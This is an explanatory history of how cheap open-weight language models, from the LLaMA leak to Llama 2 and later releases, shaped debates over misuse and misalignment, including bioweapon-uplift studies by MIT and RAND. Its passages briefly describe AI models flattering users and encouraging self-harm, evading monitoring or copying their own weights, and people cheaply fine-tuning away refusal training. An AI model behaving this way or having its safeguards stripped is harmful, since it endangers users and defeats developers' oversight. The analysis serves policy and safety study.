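# How cheap open-weight copies of frontier AI changed views of misuse and misalignment, 2023 to 2025

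## What open-weight release is, and the two dangers people weighed

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it turns a question into an answer. Anyone can then download, run and alter the model. In early 2023 the companies with the most capable language models kept their weights private and sold access over the internet. By the end of 2025, after a leak from Meta, a series of deliberate releases and, in January 2025, a low-cost model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, anyone could download models not far behind the best private ones. These events intensified a disagreement among researchers, funders and governments about which danger deserved attention first. Some worried most about misuse, the harm that people do with AI on purpose, and others about misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that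 its developers and users did not intend.

### What a downloaded file allows

A developer can share or withhold each part of a model separately. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the architecture (code that defines the model's structure), the weights, the training code, and the inference code that runs the finished model. The weights are the result of training, which is expensive. A competent programmer can write inference code without the developer's help, and in 2023 the weights usually took up less than 256 gigabytes, small enough to copy onto a portable drive.

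Companies often call such releases open source, which overstates what they share. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that nobody can rebuild the model from scratch without the training data and code. They also doubt that licences restrain determined users, and cite allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's models even though Meta's terms forbade it.

Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service, such as a website like ChatGPT or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international panel of experts, contains a scale of openness that runs from models no outsider can use, such as Google's Flamingo, through services that let customers adapt a model without seeing its weights, to models released with their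 data and code.

Publishing a model's weights has three main consequences, according to NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a study by the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency. People can customise the model in ways its developer never planned. The developer can no longer withdraw it or police its use. Users can run it on their own or rented machines, where the developer can't see what they do with it. A hospital, for example, may want to run a model on its own machines so that patients' records never leave the building.

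Nobody can reverse an open-weight release. Hosting sites can delete a file, which stops many casual users, but anyone who has a copy can pass it on. The French company Mistral AI published one of its models, Mixtral 8x7B, over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central operator to receive a takedown request. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but people who hold the weights can remove those refusals cheaply. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites researchers who did it to a large 2023 model for under $200 of computing. Users also trick closed models into answering, but the developer of a closed model can notice the weakness and fix it for everyone at once.

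### The cost of training, adapting and running a model

A headline about cheap AI can refer to the cost of training a model from scratch, adapting an existing one, or running it. These costs differ so much that an argument about one has little bearing on the others.

Training a model from scratch is the largest cost. In 2023, Seger and colleagues put the computing cost of a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence at the time, at $10 million to $100 million, and cited a projection that it would reach $1 billion to $10 billion in the coming years. By 2026, developing a leading model cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of June 2020, cost at least $4.6 million to train by the estimate that Seger and colleagues use. By September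 2022, better chips and algorithms had cut the theoretical cost of an equally powerful model to $450,000, about a tenth as much. Judging who can build a given model therefore requires considering both the rising cost of frontier models and the falling cost of matching older ones.

Distillation lowers the cost of training further. A developer collects a strong model's answers and trains another model on them, which saves much of the work of gathering good examples and much of the computing needed to learn from poorer ones. This requires access only to the strong model's answers, not its weights, so a company that guards its weights but sells access to the model still exposes some of what it paid to develop. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, proposes that closed developers sell American open-weight laboratories the right to distill their models.

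Adapting an existing model costs far less than training a new one. The usual method is fine-tuning, which continues the training of a finished model on a small set of new examples, such as legal documents or text in a language the developer neglected. The model's weights already contain the general ability, and the extra training only adjusts them. Seger and colleagues judged that the knowledge from a graduate course in machine learning would be enough, although experience helps when a training run goes wrong. NTIA expected the gap in cost between adapting a model and training one to keep widening.

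Running a model is a separate, continuing expense that depends heavily on the model's size. Compression reduces this expense by shrinking the model. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, and pruning deletes weights that contribute little; neither requires new data. A model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes at the common 16 bits per weight. Quantizing it to 4 bits loses some quality but reduces it to 3.5 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of an ordinary laptop.

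The same arithmetic gives a much higher figure for the largest models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 3 trillion weights, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). Even at 4 bits each, they would fill 1.5 terabytes. Moonshot itself has struggled with running costs. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that the company stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled the earlier Kimi K3 in July 2026, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Publishing the weights allowed other organisations to host the model on their own machines.

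These differences affect who can do harm with a published model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the largest open models mainly help malicious groups that have money and expertise, since serving and fine-tuning them still takes substantial computing. That seems right at the moment of release, although a group without its own data centre can rent one from a cloud company, which might notice the misuse. The computing needed also falls over time, as smaller models catch up with the large ones of a year or two before. The cost of training gives no protection once one developer has paid it and published the model.

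### Misuse and misalignment

Misuse occurs when a person deliberately uses a model to cause harm. In a comment to the US government, OpenAI (2024) described working with Microsoft to find and disrupt several state-backed hacking groups that were using its GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 models to assist their operations. The company argued that it could not have done this if it had published the models' weights, because the hackers would have run the models on their own hardware without any contact with OpenAI. This reasoning is hard to dispute, even though OpenAI sells access to closed models and so has an interest in the conclusion.

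A misaligned model can behave in unwanted ways without anyone asking it to. In a mild example from April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which many ChatGPT users relied on at the time, and the new version flattered people excessively and encouraged self-harm. Outside evaluators identified the problem, and OpenAI went back to the previous version (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*). In the severe case, called loss of control, people can no longer correct or stop a misaligned system. Seger and colleagues write that models might evade monitoring, acquire money and computing power without permission, or copy their own weights out of the developer's control, but they consider these possibilities more speculative than the risks of misuse.

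President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered both dangers. It defined a class of powerful models partly by the serious risks they could pose, such as helping non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

Wider access affects misuse and misalignment differently. The more people have a model, the more likely it is that one of them means harm. Suppose one user in a million would use it to attack a hospital's computers. A company that runs the model through customer accounts can look for that user, which it couldn't do if it had published the weights for anyone to download. A misaligned model is dangerous even inside a careful company with no outside customers, so restricting access does less to prevent the harm. People also have to be able to examine the model to find the fault.

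Open release affects misuse fairly directly, by giving malicious users a tool that no one can take back or monitor. The added harm, which people in later debates called marginal risk, depends on what textbooks, search engines and earlier models already offer. Defenders get the tool as well. Tse and colleagues note that security teams can inspect and adapt open models and run them on their own systems to look for vulnerabilities, without waiting for a supplier.

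Open-weight release can both increase and reduce the risk of misalignment. Some research on alignment, and some on interpretability (the study of the computations inside a model), requires the weights, because a service returns only answers. Casper and colleagues credit R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek released in January 2025, with making independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier. OpenAI preferred to offer its models as services, but it also listed academic study of model internals among the benefits of open weights. Seger and colleagues had already responded to this kind of argument by suggesting that developers could give vetted researchers and auditors special access without publishing the weights. That would provide part of the benefit at less risk, but companies could choose their own examiners unless a government intervened, which Seger and colleagues wanted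 governments to be ready to do.

However, a developer cannot fix faults in copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. OpenAI could not withdraw gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released in August 2025, the way it withdrew its flattering update. People were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote, and a corrected version would help only those who chose to install it. Well-meaning users can also do damage, since fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes weakens a model's safety training without anybody noticing.

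It is unclear how much this adds to the risk of losing control. Tse and colleagues left loss of control out of their list of risks because, they say, there is no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does. One of the two organisations behind their framework, Z.AI, develops open-weight models and would benefit from that finding. Their list still covers some related risks. Under accidents, they include flaws that spread from a shared base model to everything built on it. One of their examples is an ability to game the monitoring of a model in use, which many safety researchers would classify as misalignment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) credits open models with spreading power more widely and enabling safety research, but warns that some could allow acute misuse even with safeguards.

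### The position in early 2023

The leading developers had not always kept their weights private. When OpenAI built GPT-2 in 2019, few models could write coherent paragraphs, and the company worried about uses such as phishing emails. It released progressively larger versions, and published the full model's weights after seeing no significant misuse. A year later it offered the much stronger GPT-3 only through an API. OpenAI said at the time that sales would help pay for its research, and that an API would let it respond to abuse, whereas it could not adjust access to a published model if harmful uses emerged.

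Other companies made similar choices about their strongest language models. DeepMind kept Chinchilla entirely private, and during 2023 OpenAI and Anthropic offered GPT-4 and Claude 2 to the public only as services. Some other models had been released openly, including the volunteer group EleutherAI's language model GPT-J, Stability AI's image generator Stable Diffusion and OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper. But according to Seger and colleagues, only large technology companies, states and well-funded start-ups could afford to train a frontier language model.

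Much safety planning took that short list for granted. Typical proposals asked developers to test a model before release, hold it back if it did badly, watch how customers used it, and withdraw it if something went wrong. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal policy for catastrophic risks, followed this pattern. As the company described it in March 2024, staff rated a model's danger in areas such as cyberattack and biological weapons, and the company promised not to deploy the model unless safeguards brought every rating down to medium or below. Such a plan works as long as every organisation with a dangerous model adopts it and keeps hold of the weights. When Tse and colleagues adapted a general risk framework to open models in 2026, they found that many of its procedures depended on the developer being able to restrict access, monitor use or roll back a release.

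The falling price of GPT-3's abilities was already a reason to doubt that the list would stay short. OpenAI acknowledged in 2024 that the frontier abilities of that time would eventually spread widely, and it urged governments to prepare, for example by improving the screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

According to People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), the strongest open-weight models in late 2026 are mostly Chinese, led by Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose full weights Moonshot released in November. The United States still competes. Amazon (2026) reported that its new open-weight model, Ergo, beat all other American open-weight models on the coding tests Amazon chose, but trailed Kimi on several of them. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January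 2026.

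## The LLaMA leak and the first cheap copies, 2023

In March 2023 someone posted the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models from Meta, online without the company's permission. According to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, this was the first leak of a major technology firm's proprietary AI model. Within two weeks hobbyists were running LLaMA on laptops, and Stanford researchers had spent less than $600 turning its smallest version into an assistant that seemed about as good as one of OpenAI's models.

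### From an application form to a laptop

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion weights. It published the code but gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved case by case, under a noncommercial licence. Meta wrote in *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) that the licence was meant to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse". It wanted outside researchers to study problems such as bias and false statements, which few could do because the equipment for training large models cost so much.

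The models were small for what they could do. The accompanying paper, *LLaMA* (2023), reports that the version with 13 billion weights outperformed GPT-3, which was more than ten times its size. Meta had trained the models on 1 to 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of publicly available text.

On 3 March a user of the anonymous message board 4chan posted a BitTorrent link to the whole package. The download was 219 gigabytes, according to gHacks' *Brace for impact*. Someone proposed adding the link to Meta's LLaMA page on the code-sharing site GitHub. Meta did not deny the leak. It defended its policy of sharing models with researchers and sent takedown requests to sites that hosted copies. Matthew Di Ferrante, an engineer who compared the leaked files with the official ones, told The Verge that they matched (*Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online*).

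Most people could do little with the files at first. LLaMA could continue a text, but Meta had not trained it to hold a conversation. Stella Biderman, who directed the research group EleutherAI, told The Verge that most people did not own hardware that could run the largest version.

The smaller versions soon ran on much less powerful hardware. On 10 March Georgi Gerganov, a developer in Sofia, released llama.cpp, a program that quantized LLaMA to 4 bits per weight so that it would run on a MacBook. He warned users that he had written it in an evening and had "no idea if it works correctly", but it did work. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment* (2023), described running the 7-billion-parameter version that night and the 13-billion-parameter version the next morning. Two days after Gerganov's release, another developer ran the smallest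 model on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobbyist computer, at about ten seconds per token. A day later somebody ran it on a Pixel 6 phone at 26 seconds per token, a speed at which a short paragraph takes about an hour. Both were too slow to be practical, but the laptop version was usable, and by mid-April Willison was running a chatbot based on LLaMA inside a web browser.

### What Alpaca's $600 paid for

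LLaMA still lacked the training that makes a model follow instructions. For that training, companies such as OpenAI had paid people to write and rate large numbers of example answers. The Stanford project *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, mid-March 2023) used an existing OpenAI model to write the examples instead.

They started with 175 human-written pairs of instructions and answers. They gave samples of these to text-davinci-003, a model from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 series, and had it generate more. This produced 52,000 demonstrations for less than $500 in API fees. They then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA on the demonstrations for three hours, using eight data-centre chips that cost less than $100 to rent.

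The five students on the project tested Alpaca by comparing its answers with those of text-davinci-003, without knowing which model had written each one. The test instructions covered everyday tasks such as writing emails and social media posts. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89.

The blind design limited how far the students could favour their own model. But it is harder to judge whether an answer is true than whether an email reads well. Taori and colleagues acknowledged that their test was small, and noticed that Alpaca made things up often, even compared with text-davinci-003. For example, it gave the capital of Tanzania as Dar es Salaam, which was the capital only until 1974.

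The $600 also leaves out the cost of LLaMA. In *Could you train a ChatGPT-beating model for $85,000* (2023), Willison multiplied the chip-hours Meta had reported by a rough rental price of $1 an hour. Training the smallest LLaMA took 82,432 chip-hours, or about $82,000. The whole project, including experiments and all four model sizes, came to about $7.4 million. Alpaca's budget was therefore less than 1% of the cost of the model it adapted, and the Stanford group also benefited from whatever OpenAI had spent on text-davinci-003.

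A later project indicates how much of Alpaca's quality came from this free start. In October 2025, Willison (2025) described nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's code for training a small chatbot from scratch. About $100 of computing produced a model that could just about hold a conversation, and three times as much training produced one slightly better than GPT-2, from 2019.

Taori and colleagues acknowledged that describing their recipe would show everyone, including malicious people, that such a model was feasible, but they judged that the benefits to research outweighed this risk. Once the recipe was public, they argued, releasing the data, the training code and the weights would add "minimal further risk", because the recipe was so simple that anyone interested could follow it. Events soon supported this claim: within days, the company Replicate had repeated the training and published a tutorial.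 The researchers' reasoning was an early version of the marginal-risk argument. It works well for the weights, but they justified publishing the recipe only by briefly weighing risks and benefits, without evidence about misuse. They published the data at once and asked Meta for guidance before releasing any weights.

They also put a demonstration of Alpaca online, with a content filter and a hidden watermark in its output, but soon took it down. They cited hosting costs and the inadequacy of the filter, and said the demonstration had mostly served its purpose.

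Other groups quickly extended the method. On 30 March the Vicuna Team (2023), from several American universities and one in Abu Dhabi, released a chatbot made by fine-tuning the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations. Users had already posted these on the website ShareGPT, so the team did not have to pay OpenAI for them. Training cost around $300. The team claimed that Vicuna had more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality, based on GPT-4's scoring of answers to 80 questions, in which Vicuna received 638 points and ChatGPT 693. The team called this evaluation "fun and non-scientific" and warned that GPT-4 was a poor judge of mathematics and programming.

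### The "no moat" memo

Some people inside the large companies took these results seriously. In early April Luke Sernau, a senior software engineer at Google, posted a memo internally arguing that Google and OpenAI were losing to open developers. Colleagues shared it thousands of times, according to *'We have no secret sauce'* (Love, Metz and Alba, 2023). The consulting firm SemiAnalysis published the memo on 4 May in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (Patel and Ahmad, 2023), but said it disagreed with it. A moat, in business slang, is an advantage that competitors cannot easily copy.

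Sernau's case depended heavily on a technique called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's weights, while LoRA leaves them unchanged and learns a compact correction to add to them. A language model stores most of its weights in large grids of numbers, or matrices. If one such matrix, W, has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a full correction to it contains about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA writes the correction as a product, BA, where B has 4,096 rows and, for instance, only 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. The adapted matrix is W + BA, and training has to find only 65,536 numbers, 1/256 as many. Sernau wrote that LoRA could shrink the correction by a factor of up to several thousand.

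Corrections this small cost about $100 to make, and people could share them separately from Meta's weights and add one to another. Sernau concluded that many cheap improvements would pile up faster than a large company could retrain a giant model, so small models would win in the long run. He wrote that outsiders were doing things "with $100 and 13B params" that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion parameters. He expected customers to refuse to pay for a restricted model when a comparable one was free.

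He also wrote that the control Google and OpenAI kept over the use of their models was "a fiction", since anyone with a forbidden purpose could choose a free model instead. He recommended that Google publish the weights of some of its small models. Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind, later told The Verge that he believed the memo was genuine but that he disagreed with its conclusions.

The memo's evidence that open models had nearly caught up came mostly from people's preferences. One example was Koala, a chatbot from the University of California, Berkeley. In more than half of comparisons, users either preferred Koala to ChatGPT or had no preference.

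### Copying style and copying ability

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this claim most directly. Seven of its eight authors had helped create Koala. The team trained its own imitations of ChatGPT and measured them in two ways.

"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" tested imitation of ChatGPT on three models, GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights and the two smallest versions of LLaMA. For broad imitation, the researchers gathered about 50,000 conversations from ShareGPT and some 37,000 ChatGPT answers from other public collections. They fine-tuned the models on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of this material. For narrow imitation, they had ChatGPT generate 6,000 short factual questions with answers, modelled on Natural Questions, a test of general knowledge.

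About 70 crowd workers then compared the broad imitations' answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which model wrote which. They rated around 70% of the best imitation's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. Gudibande and colleagues write that the result surprised them.

Standard tests with known answers gave a very different result. Broad imitation failed to improve the models on any of the benchmarks, which covered academic subjects, factual knowledge and programming, and in some cases it made them worse. The scores on Natural Questions show the pattern:

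| Model | Before imitation | After broad imitation | After narrow imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion weights | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA, 13 billion weights | 20 | 15 | 27 |

ChatGPT itself scored 31. Adding more broad imitation data did not help, but starting from a larger base model did.

The crowd workers had been responding to style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, plain LLaMA did the same 13% of the time, and the imitation with the most training did so 81% of the time. A second ChatGPT answer to the same prompt matched the first 83% of the time. The share of answers that GPT-4 judged authoritative in tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, ChatGPT and the imitation both answered a technical question about machine learning with an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct, but the imitation's was wrong throughout.

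Gudibande and colleagues' explanation for this is that a model acquires its knowledge in the original training, from perhaps a thousand times as much text as the imitation data contains. Fine-tuning mainly teaches it how to present that knowledge. A few thousand examples are enough to teach a model to open with a confident overview, but they can't supply the facts that should go into it. They may even do harm, because training a model to give answers beyond its knowledge teaches it to guess.

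The paper acknowledges some limits. ChatGPT's developers might have trained it on some of the test questions, which would exaggerate the gap. The experiments also used only the simplest way of learning from another model's outputs. Some later work obtained real gains. *Mind's Mirror* (2023), presented partly as a reply, trained small models on a larger model's written reasoning and on the larger model's assessments of its own answers, and scores rose on three benchmarks. On one of them, training on the reasoning as well as the answers raised accuracy from 41.6% to 45.1%. These gains fit the first paper's finding about narrow imitation quite well, since the small models had practised the kinds of task on the tests. Distillation became much more powerful when developers applied it to reasoning models in 2025.

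Sernau's memo was half right about 2023. Adapting a model had become so cheap that a company could no longer protect itself with fine-tuning alone, and Gudibande and colleagues agree that if two groups have equally good base models, either can easily copy the other's manner. But Sernau was wrong to treat the base model as a minor advantage that quick improvements would overcome. Open developers had a good base model because Meta had spent millions of dollars on one and then lost control of it. To get a better one, they would need somebody to spend a good deal more and publish the result.

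For misuse, this made releasing a strong base model a more serious step than the cheap copying that followed. The results on narrow tasks are less reassuring, because 6,000 examples were enough for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA to close more than half of its gap to ChatGPT on one kind of question, and a criminal may need only one kind of skill. But to collect such examples, the criminal would have to get a closed model to answer thousands of suspicious requests, which its developer could notice and refuse.

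### Warnings and defences

Most of the early warnings concerned ordinary crime. Jeffrey Ladish, a cybersecurity researcher, told people on Twitter to expect "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts" and called the release of such models a terrible idea. Willison worried about romance scams, disinformation and automated radicalization. He had seen the companies' control over their services as a thin layer of defence, which was now gone. He dismissed the idea that the model on his laptop, which struggled to answer questions, might "break free and take over the world".

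In CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, argued that every additional release was a roll of the dice, because someone might discover a dangerous ability in a model that thousands of people already had. He saw a race to the bottom in which companies gained attention by giving more away, and he noted that policy discussions were moving toward controlling the spread of both models and the computers used to train them.

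The Center for AI Safety, a research group known for warning about human extinction from AI, treated the leak as a security problem. Its *AI Safety Newsletter #4* supported selective sharing, in which academics and officials receive a model before anonymous internet users do. It compared this to the film industry, which marks the advance copies it sends to critics so that it can trace a leak. AI developers might encrypt their weights or hide a distinguishing flaw in each copy, but the group concluded that no good method yet existed. The same issue separately reported the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's fear of AI "going rogue" and did not suggest that the leak made this more likely.

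Marking each copy of LLaMA would help identify who leaked it, but would not undo the leak. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University pointed out that thousands of people had access to the model, so at least one of them would very likely want to leak it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also replied to the warnings about crime, in AI as Normal Technology's *The LLaMA is out of the bag*. They wrote that slightly weaker models had been free to download for years, and that they knew of no documented malicious use apart from one research study. They thought this was because writing the text had always been easier than spreading disinformation or finding the few people who will fall for a scam. They proposed treating the leak as a test, with people lowering their estimate of the risk if reports of malicious use stayed rare over the next few months.

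The leak was a fair test of spam and propaganda, but it could reveal little about the dangers of stronger models. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged weak points in their case, adding a note with early examples of criminals trying to write malware with ChatGPT and withdrawing a supporting argument about Nigerian scammers after learning that field research contradicted it. They took no position on whether companies should publish weights. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that a 4chan user turned LLaMA into a chatbot that others prompted to produce hate speech. The user said he had obtained his copy legitimately.

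Di Ferrante, another defender of openness, told The Verge that free models prevented a monopoly by OpenAI and a few others. Supporters of open release also argued, on safety grounds, that only wide testing would uncover a model's weaknesses. Biderman supported open research but regretted the leak, because companies that could not trust academics with a model would share less with them.

### The senators' letter

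On 6 June 2023 Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as the leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (2023). Their opening sentence lists the harms they had in mind as "spam, fraud, malware, privacy violations, harassment, and other wrongdoing", and they later add self-harm, antisemitism and obscene material involving children. They do not mention loss of control, or an AI system acting against its developer's intentions. They also do not mention biological weapons, which dominated the argument over open models later that year.

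The senators noted that ChatGPT refused to write a note from someone pretending to be a person's son and asking for money, while LLaMA complied. They cited this as evidence that Meta had done little to prevent abuse. The difference is unsurprising, because Meta had not trained LLaMA to refuse requests as OpenAI had trained ChatGPT. The senators also mentioned people who used LLaMA to automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, and claimed that Stanford had withdrawn Alpaca over incorrect and troubling answers, a somewhat harsher account than Stanford's own.

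They conceded that publishing a full model allows research and testing that closed systems make difficult, and lets a larger community find and fix vulnerabilities. They also warned that concentrating AI in a few companies could stifle competition, and said that open-source AI could help make systems "robust and safe". They argued for central control on the grounds that a company can update a closed model when people abuse it, but they limited this argument to "this stage of technology's development".

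They mainly complained that Meta should have known LLaMA would spread, and they could find no sign that it had assessed the consequences beforehand. They gave the company nine days to answer questions about how it had vetted researchers, whether it had considered offering LLaMA through an API, and what it had done to trace misuse since the leak. In one question about future releases, they asked whether Meta had rules for withholding a model that was "highly capable of performing particular tasks".

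Supporters of open models took the letter as a threat. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, told VentureBeat that lawmakers could restrict open-source AI through intimidation, without passing a rule. Vipul Ved Prakash, who had built a widely used spam filter, said that spammers had far cheaper ways to write messages than running a language model. He also had a stake in the debate, since his company, Together, was building open models.

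Christopher Manning, director of the Stanford AI Lab, accepted that people could use LLaMA for spam or disinformation. But he did not consider its release an unacceptable risk, because it was weaker than the best closed models and not dramatically larger than models that were already freely available. By the time the senators wrote, a government-backed institute in the United Arab Emirates had released Falcon, a model with 40 billion weights that Manning considered better than LLaMA. He doubted that keeping LLaMA private would have done much to limit the spread of such models.

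## Llama 2 and the dispute over bioweapon evidence, 2023 to 2024

In July 2023, the month after the senators wrote to Zuckerberg, Meta published the weights of Llama 2, the successor to LLaMA, this time on purpose. It had trained the chat version to refuse dangerous requests, which addressed one of the senators' complaints. *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) reports that within two days someone had fine-tuned the version with 7 billion weights to remove the refusals and had posted the result online. An altered copy of the largest version, with 70 billion weights, later cost $200 to make, while renting the chips to train the original would have cost roughly $3 million to $6 million.

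### From spam to pandemics

After Llama 2, people could expect Meta to keep publishing strong models, so those who worried about open weights began to argue about what the next few releases might do. Critics of the LLaMA leak had mostly predicted spam and fraud, which cause many small harms that people can count and respond to. In the second half of 2023 they talked more about biological weapons, which could kill millions in a single attack. Narayanan and Kapoor had proposed releasing a model and waiting for reports of misuse when the concern was spam, but nobody could propose that for biological weapons.

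Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave Congress a similar warning in July 2023. He said that AI systems could already fill in some of the harder steps in making a biological weapon, though incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating two to three years ahead, he saw a substantial risk that they would fill in all the missing pieces unless developers added safeguards. But anyone with $200 could remove the safeguards from an open model.

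Anthropic based the warning on more than 150 hours of testing with biosecurity experts and wrote that the effect was probably small but growing fairly fast. It did not publish the data. The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, who quotes both statements in *Propaganda or Science* (2023), complained that outsiders could not tell what "small" meant, or whether the experts had spent as long searching the internet for the same information.

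In response to this worry, Seger and colleagues recommended that developers and governments recognise that some highly capable models "will be too risky to open-source, at least initially". They expected such models in the near future, and said in a footnote that they were not calling existing models too risky. But they cited biological weapons among their main examples of the risk, which raised the question of what evidence anyone had that models could help people make them.

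### The MIT exercise

Gopal and colleagues, who worked at MIT and the biosecurity group SecureBio, tried to supply evidence in October 2023. They recruited 17 people, from non-experts to graduate students in biology, and asked them to play bioterrorists who wanted to obtain a virus from a historical pandemic. The researchers chose a virus they expected to spread poorly today because people have immunity to its descendants.

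The participants questioned two copies of the largest Llama 2. One was Meta's chat version, and the other was the $200 copy, which the researchers had trained further on published virology papers. Participants had to state openly that their purpose was to kill people. This rule was meant to simulate a future in which models with strong safeguards would refuse anyone who announced such a plan. The difference between the two copies' answers would then indicate what people could get by removing the safeguards.

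Eleven of the 17 participants followed the rule closely. Meta's version almost always refused their requests, while the altered copy nearly always tried to help, sometimes after a remark about ethics. All but one participant found the altered copy much more useful. The researchers then compared the chat logs with a private checklist of the information an attacker would need. Nobody collected enough in one to three hours, although one person came very close. The models also invented references, and participants lost a good deal of time trying to find them.

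Gopal and colleagues concluded that releasing the weights of future, more capable models would spread the ability to acquire biological weapons, however well the developer had safeguarded them. The exercise supports part of this conclusion, because it showed that others could cheaply undo the training that made Meta's model refuse requests. But no participants used the internet alone, so the exercise could not show that the altered model helped anyone more than a search engine would have. The researchers reported that they could extract all the key information in under an hour, but they already knew which answers were false.

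### What would count as evidence

1a3orn set two requirements for anyone who wanted to restrict open models because of bioweapon risk. The "principle of substitution" requires evidence that a model provides information people can't easily get elsewhere. The "blocker principle" requires evidence that a lack of such information is what stops people from making biological weapons. For an atomic bomb, for example, refined uranium is a bigger obstacle than knowledge of physics, so governments control uranium rather than physics textbooks.

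1a3orn then followed every citation about biological risk in the paper by Seger and colleagues. Several led to one earlier experiment, by some of the same researchers as the MIT exercise, in which students without scientific training questioned chatbots about causing a pandemic. It also had no control group. Other citations led to speculation that its author had clearly labelled as such, or to Anthropic's unpublished tests, which 1a3orn considered the best of the evidence. 1a3orn also accused Open Philanthropy, which had funded much of this work, of paying for research that could reach only one conclusion.

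The MIT group had anticipated part of the objection. They wrote that models could be dangerous without revealing anything secret because, like a patient tutor, they could help people understand difficult material faster and judge more easily whether a plan was feasible. 1a3orn answered by replacing "LLMs" with "Google search" in their paragraph. It read just as well, and hardly anyone would ban search engines because of it. 1a3orn added that if the real claim was about future models, the experiment on a current one had little to do with it.

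In the discussion under the essay, one of the MIT researchers agreed that the paper did not show that current open models raised the risk, because it lacked a comparison with Google. The group stood by its point about future models. Other readers noticed that the two sides were often discussing different models. 1a3orn conceded having paid too little attention to this, but replied that Seger and colleagues made factual claims about models indefinitely far in the future and policy recommendations for the present.

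A better argument came from readers who agreed that the experiments were weak. One asked how likely it was that an open model could substantially help cure cancer without substantially helping a bioterrorist. A supporter of open models accepted that AI would probably help with weapons, since it helps with most things, but said the same was true of paper and electric light. This reader thought the case for restriction needed evidence that AI was *more* useful for weapons than for other work. Another thought it made more sense to ask whether a model helps attackers more than defenders, but none of the 2023 experiments measured either comparison.

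Gopal and colleagues, the MIT group, proposed liability and compulsory insurance based on the rules for nuclear power, though 1a3orn wrote as if they wanted to make open models a crime. A developer whose weights were released or stolen would pay for any catastrophe above a set threshold, no matter who caused it. Insurers would have a reason to find out how dangerous a model was, and a harmless one would cost little to insure. The proposal is more flexible than a ban, but it included severe criminal penalties for going without insurance, so a developer who could not find an insurer could not legally publish.

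### RAND's comparison

In January 2024 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a study that included the missing control group. It had 12 main teams of three researchers. Each team planned a biological attack for one of four imaginary groups, such as a doomsday cult, and had seven weeks and up to 80 hours of work per member. For each scenario, one team served as the control and had only the internet, while two others also had one of two unnamed language models from the summer of 2023.

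Four biologists and four security specialists scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Each plan's viability score was the geometric mean of its biological and operational scores (the square root of their product), so a plan that was strong in one respect and hopeless in the other could not score well. One team scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations, which gave it a viability score of 2.37, compared with 2.88 for an ordinary average.

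| Teams | Average viability | Difference from internet only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only (4 teams) | 3.52 | | |
| With model A (4 teams) | 3.64 | 0.12 higher | 0.87 |
| With model B (4 teams) | 2.96 | 0.56 lower | 0.25 |
| With either model (8 teams) | 3.30 | 0.22 lower | 0.64 |

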